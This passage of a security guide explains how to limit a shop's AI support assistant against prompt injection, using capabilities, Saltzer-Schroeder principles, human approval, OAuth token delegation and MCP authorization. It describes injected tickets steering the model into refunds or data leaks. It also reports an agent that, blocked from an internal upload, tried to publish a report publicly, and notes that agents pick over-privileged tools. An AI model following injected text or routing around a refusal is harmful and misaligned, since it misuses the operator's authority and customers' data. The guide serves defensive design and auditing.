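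The worst case is therefore the right basis for setting limits, though it is a poor forecast of losses. OpenAI similarly compares an agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, and other systems cap what the worker can pay out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that such limits also protect against the model's own mistakes. A check at the point of action stops a forbidden refund whether an attacker or a model error caused it.

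### When the model chooses the capability

Capabilities solved the problem in Hardy's case, so they seem a natural way to impose the limits, and they do stop some attacks. If the assistant holds only a reference to the signed-in customer's account, no wording in the ticket can make it open another account.

Capabilities don't stop the injected £80 refund when the member of staff asked only for a summary. If the assistant holds a capability to refund up to £100 on that order, the model can select it, and the payment goes through because the capability is valid. Hardy's compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for which purpose. With capabilities, its code, which no user could alter, would always use the user's capability for debugging output. In the assistant, the model makes that choice after reading the attacker's text, so capabilities limit its options without ensuring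 that it chooses correctly.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) examines how well capabilities work when one agent passes work to another. Each agent receives a grant that states a purpose and lists the permitted data types, operations and destinations. An agent can narrow a grant before passing it on but cannot widen it, and revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. A program outside the model checks every proposed action that moves data. In tests with 45 injected instructions, two small models proposed what the attacker wanted 42 and 44 times, and the program blocked every attempt. Tran-Truong and colleagues note that any correct implementation would block attacks that ask for something outside the grant.

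In a more informative test with longer conversations, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the system and in 9 with it. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends must allow such leaks. Suppose the check decides only from the holder $h$, purpose $p$, operation $o$, data labels $L$, destination $s$ and the history of the grant. Because the message itself isn't among these inputs, a check that permits one harmless message to $s$ must permit every other message with the same inputs, including one that contains a secret. Anyone who can read what arrives at $s$ can then read the secret.

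The shop's replies to customers are a destination of this kind. A customer's account record might include a staff note about suspected fraud that has the same label as the rest of the record. The assistant may read the record and may email the customer, so a check that allows a reply about her refund will also allow a reply that quotes the note. Inspecting the content doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another of the *DelegateGuard* tests, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

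Capabilities protect a system only as well as they are chosen. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single unneeded external destination to the grants, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. At the shop, the website can choose the capabilities before the model reads anything, because it knows who signed in and which orders are theirs. A general-purpose assistant is harder to limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts it with a phone app, whose developer can fix the permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. An assistant gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change halfway through, so its permissions would have to change too. David C cites a simple rule under which the model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This would avoid much of the difficulty but make the assistant considerably less useful.

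### Uses to refuse

If the limits can't be made tight enough, David C advises that the system may not be a good use for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, say that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access. According to the NCSC's guidance on agents, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the benefits are most likely in repetitive, well-understood, low-risk tasks.

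David C asks only whether the organisation can tolerate the risk that remains. Demanding zero risk would be unreasonable, because every system carries some, and shops still answer customers even though human support staff also fall for false stories. The answer can differ from one tool to the next, so the shop could take away the refund tool and still have the assistant draft replies for staff to send.

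To apply the test, the shop has to decide which losses it could bear if the worst case happened once. It can limit the loss from refunds with a cap of £100 per order and a daily total, which is needed because an attacker might obtain refunds on many orders. The shop may recover some of that money, but it can't take back 40,000 customers' personal details once somebody has copied them. It could reasonably accept an assistant that pays small refunds under both caps, and refuse to let any assistant that reads tickets use a login with access to every account.

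## Security by design: the older principles and how far they carry over

A £100 refund cap in the payment system holds even when a ticket misleads the model, and customers don't have to do anything to benefit from it. Security by design builds such protections into the architecture and makes the maker, rather than users, responsible for keeping the system secure. The maker of the support assistant is the shop, because although it bought the model from another company, it wrote the tools and chose the credentials, and its customers can't change either.

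### From 1975 to the campaigns of the 2020s

The classic list of principles comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which dealt with computers shared by many people. By then, penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to. Nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn from experience.

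"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes its design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, someone should check whether the violation causes a real problem. An auditor can use the principles the same way, to decide where to look.

The list has lasted, but with changes. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* examines how the 1975 list differs from the principles in a later textbook. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that the most prominent addition is defence in depth, which means arranging several barriers so that one still holds when another fails.

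In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, and eight more agencies joined them for an update that October. The guide responds to a complaint, stated in CISA's *Secure by Design*, that too much of the work of staying secure falls on consumers and small organisations. It distinguishes secure by design products, whose makers treat security as a goal before development starts, from secure by default products, which are safe to use out of the box and include security features in the price.

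CISA also ran a voluntary pledge for software companies. About 300 had signed by April 2025, when two officials who had helped lead the campaign resigned, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Three months later, Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025) reported that the agency probably couldn't invest more in the programme.

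### A legal duty in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns much of this into law. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market. Makers must design, develop and produce these products with a level of cybersecurity that fits the risks. An annex adds more specific duties, such as secure default settings and protection from unauthorised access. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

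The shop's assistant would probably fall outside the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Under guidance the European Commission published in July 2026, the Act covers an app that a customer installs on her phone, but generally not a web application that she reaches only through a browser (Addleshaw Goddard, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). The guidance isn't legally binding (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). If the shop also offered a phone app whose support chat couldn't work without the assistant, the Act might cover the assistant as part of the app. A company that sells support software for other shops to install has a clearer duty under the Act.

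Where the Act does apply, it is stricter than the NCSC's advice that organisations ask whether they can tolerate the remaining risk. Orrick explains that a maker must measure risk against the legal threshold, not against its own tolerance or costs. If the available safeguards aren't enough, the maker may have to change what the product does.

### The eight principles

| Principle | Definition |
|---|---|
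| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection mechanism as small and simple as possible |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object for authority |
| Open design | Don't depend on keeping the design secret |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys instead of one |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the rights the job needs |
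| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that users share and all depend on |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy enough that people routinely use it correctly |

Writers on agents mostly focus on least privilege and complete mediation. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, treats both as fundamental and mentions fail-safe defaults and economy of mechanism only as further principles that can apply. The other six principles are also worth an auditor's time because they help find different faults, such as a shared cache or an approval screen that nobody reads.

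None of the eight principles deals directly with secure information flow, which concerns where data may go after a program has read it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) analysed 11 real attacks on agents and found that most violated secure information flow. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss it separately, as "putting strings on information". In their example, a tax adviser may see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Computer systems that could enforce such limits were rare in 1975.

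### Fail-safe defaults

The argument for refusing by default is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a programmer forgets to permit something, a legitimate user soon complains. Under the opposite default, the mistake is forgetting to forbid something, and the hole may stay open for years because the system still works normally.

If the shop adds a fifth tool, for changing delivery addresses, a fail-safe default prevents the assistant from using it until someone writes a rule that says when it may. Ji and colleagues' SEAGENT, by contrast, allows a call that matches no rule.

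*Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security firm NCC Group, describes a common mistake in which developers write a separate permission check for each function the model can call and eventually forget one. NCC Group recommends that the surrounding code instead pass each function the signed-in user's session token, the credential the website already uses to recognise them. A function that receives no valid token does not run, so a developer who forgets the token ends up with a broken tool, which is much easier to notice than a missing check.

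Errors need a safe default too. The refund tool, for example, needs one for when the code that looks up earlier refunds on an order doesn't respond. The auditor can switch off that code in a test copy and request £20. If the refund goes through, an attacker may be able to get past the £100 limit by overloading the lookup.

The original argument is weaker for agents because it assumes that a wrongly refused user will complain, whereas an agent may look for another route. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident in which the company's programming agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A refusal is safe only if the alternatives are also safe, so the auditor should check what the agent tries after a refusal.

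Permissions are also harder to set for a general-purpose agent because its task can change halfway through. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in a software project and then to summarise it. Summarising doesn't require write access to the comment box, but by then the agent's input contains untrusted text, which could lead the system to set the wrong permissions for the new task.

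### Economy of mechanism

Ordinary use doesn't reveal flaws in a protection mechanism, because ordinary users don't try forbidden actions. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that people must inspect the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if it is small. At the shop, a policy check could decide on refunds. A policy check is code outside the model that allows or denies a proposed tool call by fixed rules. The refund check would need the amount, the earlier refunds on the order and the rights of the person behind the request, and it might be 30 lines long.

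A model is very large, and nobody can read through its numerical parameters to find out which tickets will produce a refund. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as a problem for the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the rest to be secure. They compare the model to the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running stored data as instructions. Programmers can build on that setting because it works every time. If a model refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, attackers can use search techniques to find inputs in the remaining 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base.

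The trusted part must therefore lie outside the model, but putting it there doesn't keep it small. Zhang and colleagues propose a framework, AgentSandbox, which surrounds an agent with a component that limits the data it receives, a firewall for its messages and a filter for its results. Another component revises the data-sharing rules based on how earlier tasks went. The firewall's rules stay fixed, so that they still hold if the adaptive component goes wrong. This is a sensible precaution, and it makes the firewall the part that deserves trust. The other layers may still help, but they add code to inspect, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* warns that one defence can weaken another.

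For each limit, the auditor can identify the code that must be correct for the limit to hold, and then read that code. If the £100 limit depends on the model, or on rules that a learning component may rewrite, reading the code cannot show that the limit holds.

### Open design

A protection mechanism should still work when attackers know its design. Saltzer and Schroeder want it to depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a whole design. Many people can then review the design without weakening the mechanism. They add that secrecy is unrealistic for any system that is widely distributed. The same concern applies to a shop's AI assistant, which will answer anyone who writes a ticket.

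The usual secret in such a system is the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of the model's input. The shop should assume that customers will eventually read it. A leak does no harm if the prompt says that refunds stop at £100 and a policy check enforces that limit. But if the prompt says that staff can skip the limit by typing "heron", the word is a password, and anyone who reads the prompt can use it.

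An auditor can imagine that the shop has published its system prompt, tool descriptions and policy code, then list the attacks that would become possible. Each attack shows where the shop relies on secrecy and needs a real key or a check instead.

The principle fits the model itself less well. The shop rents the model and can't examine it, and even with the parameters, it couldn't review them as it would review code. Secrecy also has some value for defences that use a model. Someone with a copy of the filter that screens tickets can try thousands of wordings until one passes, whereas reading the policy check doesn't help anyone get a £101 refund past it. The shop can reasonably keep its filter private, as long as no limit depends on the filter.

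### Least common mechanism

Anything that several users share can carry information from one to another. Saltzer and Schroeder single out shared variables, which are stored data that more than one user's program can read or change. They also point out that a mechanism serving everyone has to satisfy the most demanding user, which is harder than satisfying one or two users.

An assistant's users may share a memory of past conversations, a document store and a cache of reusable answers. Suppose the shop's cache stores each answer under the wording of the question. A customer asks "Where is my parcel?" and the reply includes her address. The next customer to ask in the same words gets the same reply. The address leaks without an attacker, and the database cannot block the disclosure because the second question never reaches it.

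Memory creates a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent can bring up sensitive data from an earlier session, and hostile text can persist in the same way. NCC Group gives the example of a product review that makes a model include an instruction in its summary. The summary becomes part of the conversation history, so the model reads the instruction again with every later request.

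AgentSandbox deals with this by creating a new agent for each task and discarding it afterwards, along with any instructions it has picked up. A separate, persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for one user, whom they assume to be honest. The shop has 40,000 customers and can't assume they are all honest, so it would also have to keep any long-term memory separate for each customer.

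The auditor can test for leaks with two customer accounts. One sends a ticket containing an invented phrase, such as "purple anvil 77". The auditor then searches for the phrase in everything the model receives or writes while serving the other account, including search results and cached answers. Finding it proves that data can pass from one account to the other. If the phrase doesn't appear, the auditor still has to check in the code how each stored item is filed, because the test may have missed the conditions under which the cache reuses an answer.

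The system is meant to share some information between customers. If 30 customers report cracked dishes from one delivery, the assistant could serve the next customer better with that information. A staff member could add a note about the faulty batch to the document store, which would share the useful fact without sharing the tickets. All customers also share the model. This is harmless if nothing one customer types affects what another receives, but the auditor should check the provider's terms on training and caching before assuming so.

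### Separation of privilege

A bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys, and different people can hold them. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Deception is the relevant danger for a language model. If the assistant can only propose a refund and a member of staff has to approve it, a misleading ticket must deceive both.

The two keys have to be separate in the code as well as on the screen. An assistant that holds the payment key can pay without waiting for approval, even if the operator's instructions tell it to wait. The shop could instead give the payment key to a small program that pays only when it has a proposal from the assistant and an approval from a signed-in member of staff. To test whether the assistant could complete the action without approval, the auditor can leave a proposal unanswered in a test copy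 and then try to make the payment with each credential the assistant holds.

The choice of approver matters too. NCC Group recommends that the user confirm any action that changes something, through a control such as a button that doesn't depend on the agent. Its example is a shopping assistant that reads a malicious product review and tries to buy an expensive item. The user is the intended victim there and has every reason to refuse. At the shop, the customer who wrote the ticket may be the attacker, and she would confirm her own refund. Requiring her confirmation therefore doesn't protect the shop from her, though it does protect her from other people's text.

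Requiring a second key adds little protection if the same deception works on both holders. A second model that reads the same ticket may follow the same injected instruction, and a staff member who reads only the assistant's summary is relying on the assistant's account. Approval also doesn't create new rights. A staff member who may refund £100 can't authorise a £500 refund by approving it, so the policy check still has to apply after approval.

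### Psychological acceptability

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Saltzer and Schroeder ask for an interface so easy to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly, and for a mechanism that matches the user's own idea of what needs protecting. If people have to translate that idea into a very different language, they make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues add that people often reject or disable burdensome controls.

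The best published figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asks developers for permission to run commands on their computers. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

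Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. A controlled study that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and once in each session the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

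The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Asking for approval less often would therefore help, but the requests themselves also have to change.

These numbers call for caution because Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing most permission requests, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. A shop employee who is responsible for refunds might read more carefully, and "refund £80" is easier to understand than a line of shell commands. Still, the result is so low that an organisation shouldn't count on human approval unless it has measured how well its own approvers do.

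In the same data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. An auditor who records only that the product has an approval step would miss this, so the auditor also needs to check the settings people use.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a decision about the purpose of the work than with a single technical step. The comparison doesn't measure security, though, because users may reject a plan they dislike even if it isn't dangerous. Some vendors now use a model instead of a person to review actions. Anthropic does this by default for many customers but still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

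### What an approval request must show

In the example of the injected £80 refund, a member of staff asked only for a summary of a ticket. A poor approval request would show the name of the refund function, an order number, the figure 80 and an "Allow" button. The employee could approve it without noticing anything wrong. A more informative request might read: "Refund £80 to the customer's card for order 6120, a set of pans delivered in March. You asked for a summary of this ticket." The second sentence would help the employee notice the problem, because summarising a ticket doesn't require a refund.

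A request should therefore show:

- what will happen, to whom, and whether the shop can undo it;
- what the approver or another user asked the assistant to do;
- who wrote the other text that the model read, with a link to the original;
- any fact that makes the action unusual, such as an earlier refund on the same order.

Ordinary code should write the approval request from the tool call's arguments and the shop's own records. If the model writes it, an attacker who controls the model's output can make an £80 refund look like a routine status update. The code must also run exactly the call that the approver saw. Otherwise the assistant could get approval for an £8 refund and then submit one for £80.

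The shop shouldn't ask staff to make decisions that code can make. A policy check can establish whether an order belongs to the customer and whether earlier refunds have used up the £100, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Staff are more useful for judging whether a photograph shows a cracked dish or whether a story makes sense. If small refunds go through automatically under a cap and a daily total, staff see fewer requests and have more time for each.

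An auditor can test whether approval works by running a smaller version of Anthropic's study. With the shop's agreement, the auditor plants 40 improper refund requests among the ordinary ones over several weeks, makes sure that none can pay out, and counts how many the staff reject. It also helps to record the time of day and the number of earlier requests, since an average could hide a steep fall in the rejection rate towards the end of a shift.

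### Recording what happened and who caused it

Saltzer and Schroeder discuss two further ideas from physical security, which they think apply only imperfectly to computers. One is the work factor, the effort needed to defeat a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. The other is compromise recording, reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it. They compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, so the next legitimate user will know.

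Recording a breach can replace preventing it only when the owner can still do something useful afterward. An army that knows the enemy has its plan can make another one, but the shop can't change its customers' addresses once they leak. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubt that computers can guarantee a breach will be discovered, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record.

The harder problem for an assistant is recording who caused an action. Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal that several people share a "protection group". The assistant's service account works like a protection group that includes 40,000 customers and all the staff. If the database log shows only that the service account read a record at 14:06, nobody can tell from it which customer or staff member was responsible.

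The table shows what a log would need in order to attribute the injected £80 refund.

| What the log records | Entry for the £80 refund | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The signed-in user and their request | A member of staff asked for a summary | Who started the assistant |
| All text in the model's input, with the author of each part | The customer wrote the ticket | Whose words could have called for the refund |
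| The tool call, its arguments and the result | £80 on order 6120, paid | What happened |
| The credential | The shop's payment key | Which authority the assistant used |
| The policy check's decision and the version of its rules | Allowed, under £100 | Whether the check worked as written |
| The approver and the screen they saw | No approval requested | Whether a second person agreed, and to what |
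| The versions of the model, instructions and tools | Those in use that day | How to repeat the run |

The user's name alone would identify the member of staff instead of the customer. With the full input, an investigator can rerun the case and change one text at a time, as in an audit test, unless the provider has withdrawn that version of the model. Asking the assistant why it paid is less reliable because the answer comes from the same model that followed the injected instruction.

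The software around the model should write the log, under a login that the assistant can't use, to storage where nobody can change old entries. The log will contain customers' letters and account details, so it needs its own access rules and a deletion date. An auditor can test the log by picking ten refunds and trying to trace each one to the person who caused it, using only the log. The refunds should come from the payment company's records, because those include any refunds missing from the log.

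## Least privilege: whose rights the integration uses

If the database can log only "service account, 14:06" for a request, it can check only the service account's rights, which cover every customer. To apply least privilege to the support assistant, the shop first has to decide whether the database should check the assistant's rights, the customer's, or some combination of the two.

### A shared service account

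As the shop was first built, its tools log in to the database with the service account's password, no matter who wrote the ticket. A customer is entitled to one record, but the tools handling her ticket can reach 40,000 and, through the payment key, issue refunds of any size. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists this as a common anti-pattern. If developers don't pass the user's identity along with tool calls, every call runs with the agent's permissions.

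Trimming the service account's rights offers limited protection. The shop can remove the account's right to change records and hide the columns it never uses, but it can't limit the account to one customer, because the next ticket may come from any of the other 39,999. A shared account needs the rights for every ticket it might serve, which is far more than any single ticket requires. The tool's code can restrict each query to the signed-in customer, but the database can't detect when a programmer leaves that restriction out.

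A service account suits some jobs. For example, a nightly program that counts returns by product acts for the shop itself and has no signed-in user whose rights it could use.

### The user's own token

OAuth is an open standard that lets a program act on a person's account without learning her password. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe the usual steps for a Google account. The program sends the user to Google's login page, she signs in and agrees, and Google issues the program a temporary access token. Four properties of the token matter to an auditor:

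- the subject, meaning the person whose rights it carries;
- the scopes, which are the permissions attached to it, each covering a set of operations;
- the audience, meaning the service that should accept it;
- the expiry time.

Suppose the shop issues a token whose subject is the customer, with scopes for reading orders and accounts. The token is valid only at the accounts service and expires after 15 minutes. The tool's code keeps the token out of the model's input and sends it with each request. The accounts service checks the audience, expiry time and scope, then looks up only what this customer may see, so a request for the neighbour's account fails. The scope alone wouldn't have stopped that request, because it permits reading accounts without specifying whose. If the token's subject were the service account, the same scope would cover all 40,000 accounts.

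The ticket can now give access to only one account and can't trigger a refund, since customers may only request refunds. The woman with the cracked casserole dish therefore doesn't get her £18, because her token doesn't include the right to issue it.

The arrangement fails when a member of staff asks for a summary of the ticket, because the token then carries her rights. She may read any account and refund up to £100 per order, so an instruction in the ticket can again reach 40,000 accounts and trigger a refund of up to £100 on every order it can name. The token is valid and belongs to the person who started the assistant, but it doesn't record whose words prompted the call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They would judge each tool call against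 a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where the text behind the call came from. An ordinary OAuth token helps only with the first.

This objection matters more the further the reader's rights exceed the writer's. An assistant reading a customer's ticket under that customer's token has the same rights as the writer, but under an administrator's token it has far more. Even so, the employee's token is better than the payment key, which would allow a £5,000 payout.

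### An identity for the assistant, combined with the user's rights

The shop can instead give the assistant its own identity and have each request identify both the user and the assistant. The standard way to do this is token exchange, in which a program sends one token to an authorisation server and receives another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, allows for impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation the receiving service can identify only the user, while under delegation it can also identify the program acting for her. The new token can also carry fewer rights than the old one.

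At the shop, an exchange would run as follows:

1. The website obtains a token for the signed-in customer.
2. The assistant's software sends that token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity, and asks to read one account.
3. The server checks that the customer has this right and that the shop lets the assistant use it. It then issues a token that names both and lasts a few minutes.
4. The accounts service applies its rule for that pair and logs both names.

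The assistant can be restricted to reading only data that both the user is allowed to read and the shop allows the assistant to read. If the shop limits the assistant to the account of whoever wrote the ticket, instructions in the ticket can't make it read any other account, even when the employee asking for the summary has access to 40,000.

An intersection of rights would block the £18 refund, though, because the customer has no right to issue refunds. The shop has to write a separate rule for what the assistant may do when a customer asks, such as refunding up to £100 on one of her own orders, and the program that holds the payment key has to enforce that rule.

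| Whose rights the services check | What a ticket reaches when the customer starts the assistant | What it reaches when staff ask for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| The shared service account's | 40,000 accounts, refunds of any amount | The same |
| The user's | Her own account, no refunds | 40,000 accounts, up to £100 on any order |
| The assistant's and the user's together | Her own account, up to £100 on her own orders | The ticket author's account, and no refunds if the shop excludes them from summaries |

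Standards writers are moving towards combining the agent's own identity with authority delegated by the user. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft for the IETF, which sets internet standards, takes this approach and makes the user's identity part of each decision and audit record. The details aren't settled. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that token exchange has a field for the acting party, but existing standards don't define a consistent way to record delegation across different kinds of token.

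A separate identity also gives no protection if it has a broad role. Microsoft (2026) warns that a misconfigured permission may do more damage with an agent than with a traditional service account, because an agent can work across several systems in one job.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses OAuth for MCP servers on the web that require authorisation. The application first sends a request without a token. The server rejects the request, points to an authorisation server and should list the required scopes. The application opens a browser, the user approves access, and the application receives a token. In its requests to the authorisation server, the application must name the MCP server the token is for, and that MCP server must reject any token not issued for it. Authorisation servers should issue short-lived tokens, according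 to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

An MCP server must also not pass the application's token to another service. Suppose an outside company runs a parcel-tracking server for the shop and gets its data from a courier. If the server forwarded the shop's token, the courier would have to accept tokens meant for the tracking company, and a thief who copied one from the tracking company's logs could call the courier directly, bypassing any limits the tracking server applies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the courier's log might attribute the requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. The tracking server must instead obtain a separate token from the courier's authorisation server.

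That rule keeps the tokens separate but doesn't determine what the second token allows. If the tracking server uses one all-purpose credential for every client, it recreates the shared service account outside the shop's own code, and an auditor who reviews only that code won't find it.

Rights also accumulate through the protocol's method for adding them. When a token lacks a scope, the server identifies the missing one, and the application requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. This spares users repeated approvals, but an assistant that starts by reading orders and then issues one refund still holds the refund scope when it goes back to reading. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over a token's whole life, and a system can do the first without the second.

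Applications can also get too much access at the start. If a server doesn't list the scopes it needs, the application asks for every scope the server advertises. According to the protocol's security guidance, common mistakes include advertising all possible scopes and treating the scopes in a token as sufficient authorization, with no further check by the server.

All of this assumes a person at a browser. *The New MCP Roadmap*, by the protocol's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), acknowledges that more and more callers are agents that act for an absent user or pass narrower authority to other agents. It lists a standard way to recognise such agents as future work. An extension that became stable in June 2026 removes the browser step for employees. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) explains that the company's login system grants access to MCP servers according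 to each person's groups and role. Administrators get one place to set policy and one audit trail. But an employee's role stays the same whether she asks for a summary or a refund, so the extension doesn't limit her access to what each task needs.

An auditor should note which version of the MCP authentication rules each server follows. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

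### Shrinking rights from one agent to the next

When one agent gives work to another, it should pass on only the rights that the work needs. Let $R_0$ be the rights available for a ticket and $N_k$ the rights that the $k$-th agent's part of the job needs. Then

$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap N_k$$

so no agent holds a right that the agent before it lacked. Suppose the shop splits its assistant into three agents:

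- The main agent may read the customer's account and orders, and refund up to £100 on them.
- It asks a claims agent to assess the cracked dish, and grants it access to order 5512 only.
- The claims agent asks a delivery agent what the courier recorded, and grants it the delivery status of order 5512 only.

If the courier's remarks contain an injected instruction, the delivery agent can do almost nothing with it. Restricting that agent's rights limits its own actions, but the main agent reads the delivery agent's answer and may still be led to issue a refund.

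According to *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, by the security vendor Oleria, Uber does something similar in its own systems. One agent calls a second, which calls a gateway to the tools, and a token exchange at each step narrows the token's scope and records who is acting for whom.

The model often chooses $N_k$ itself, in the same output that hands over the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a way to limit the damage from a bad choice. Its system for programming agents, CapScope, sets a ceiling on rights for the whole task before the model has read any files or tool results. An agent can then propose rights for a sub-agent, but the sub-agent receives only rights within that ceiling. Text that arrives later can influence how the model divides those rights but can't add to them.

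The formula assumes a chain, but Surapani and colleagues note that real delegation also branches and merges. When it merges, a claims agent working for two customers at once might pool their rights, and one customer's ticket could then reach the other's order. When it branches, separate limits don't cap the total. If the main agent gives three sub-agents the right to refund £100 each on order 5512, each can stay within its limit while the shop pays £300, so the three need a shared record of what they have already refunded. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues conclude that limits on such combined effects are one of the two main gaps in current systems.

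### Finding the smallest set of rights

Before a fixed program runs, engineers can list the rights it needs. This is harder for an assistant, which gets its task from a typed request and chooses tools based on what it finds as it works.

Even a known task may have no single smallest set of permissions. To find out when a parcel will arrive, the assistant could use a scope that covers everything about one order or a scope that covers only delivery dates, but for every order. Neither contains the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that researchers tend to avoid this decision, either by discarding ambiguous cases or by using a cost formula to break the tie.

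#### Fixed roles

The simplest method is to give the assistant one set of rights when the shop installs it. A person can review that set once, and no model influences what it contains. Noyan describes the drawback in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*: during every task, the agent holds every tool its role might need.

Vendors also misjudge what a role needs. In late 2025, Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for outside services with the tools each connection offered, and found six cases of excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes covering 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra permissions let it change and delete emails, even though the interface described it as read-only. Claude's Gmail connection requested no more than it needed, but Claude's Google Drive connection had an optional scope for changing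 and deleting files.

Unneeded rights matter even without an attacker, because models use them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have worked.

#### Rights granted for each task

MiniScope starts the agent with no permissions. The model submits a plan of tool calls, and a solver works out the cheapest set of scopes that covers it. In slightly simplified notation, let $x_v$ be 1 if the system requests scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $c_v$ be the number of operations that $v$ permits, and let $V_i$ be the scopes that would permit call $i$. The solver finds

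$$\min \sum_v c_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in V_i} x_v \geq 1 \;\text{ for every planned call } i$$

The user then approves or refuses any new scopes, and a checker outside the model blocks calls that exceed the approved scopes. The solver is necessary because services often offer several scope paths to the same operation. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one.

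The cost formula counts the operations a scope allows but ignores how much harm they could do. If the shop had a "returns" scope for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and an "orders" scope with five harmless ways to read orders, the solver would pick "returns" for a simple lookup because it allows fewer operations, even though one of them is issuing refunds. Developers can replace the formula, and the shop's developers should do so.

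A more basic limit is that the model writes the plan. If injected text gets a deletion into the plan, the solver calculates the least privilege needed to carry out the attack, and the user has to catch it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. That is a lot to review, and people tend to approve what they are shown. MiniScope also assumes that the user is honest, but a dishonest customer at the shop would approve her own request. Finally, it does not try to stop an attack that stays within a granted scope, such as a refund of £80 instead of £18.

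#### Rights inferred by a model

Zhu and colleagues also had models choose the scopes. The models received the plan and the full list of what each scope permits, so they only had to find the smallest set of scopes that the plan needed. The proprietary models, including GPT-5, matched the solver on 70% to 83% of requests, and the open models on 20% to 34%. These models are now more than a year old, and the requests were synthetic. But the solver finds the exact answer quickly and costs nothing per request, so there is no reason to give this job to a model.

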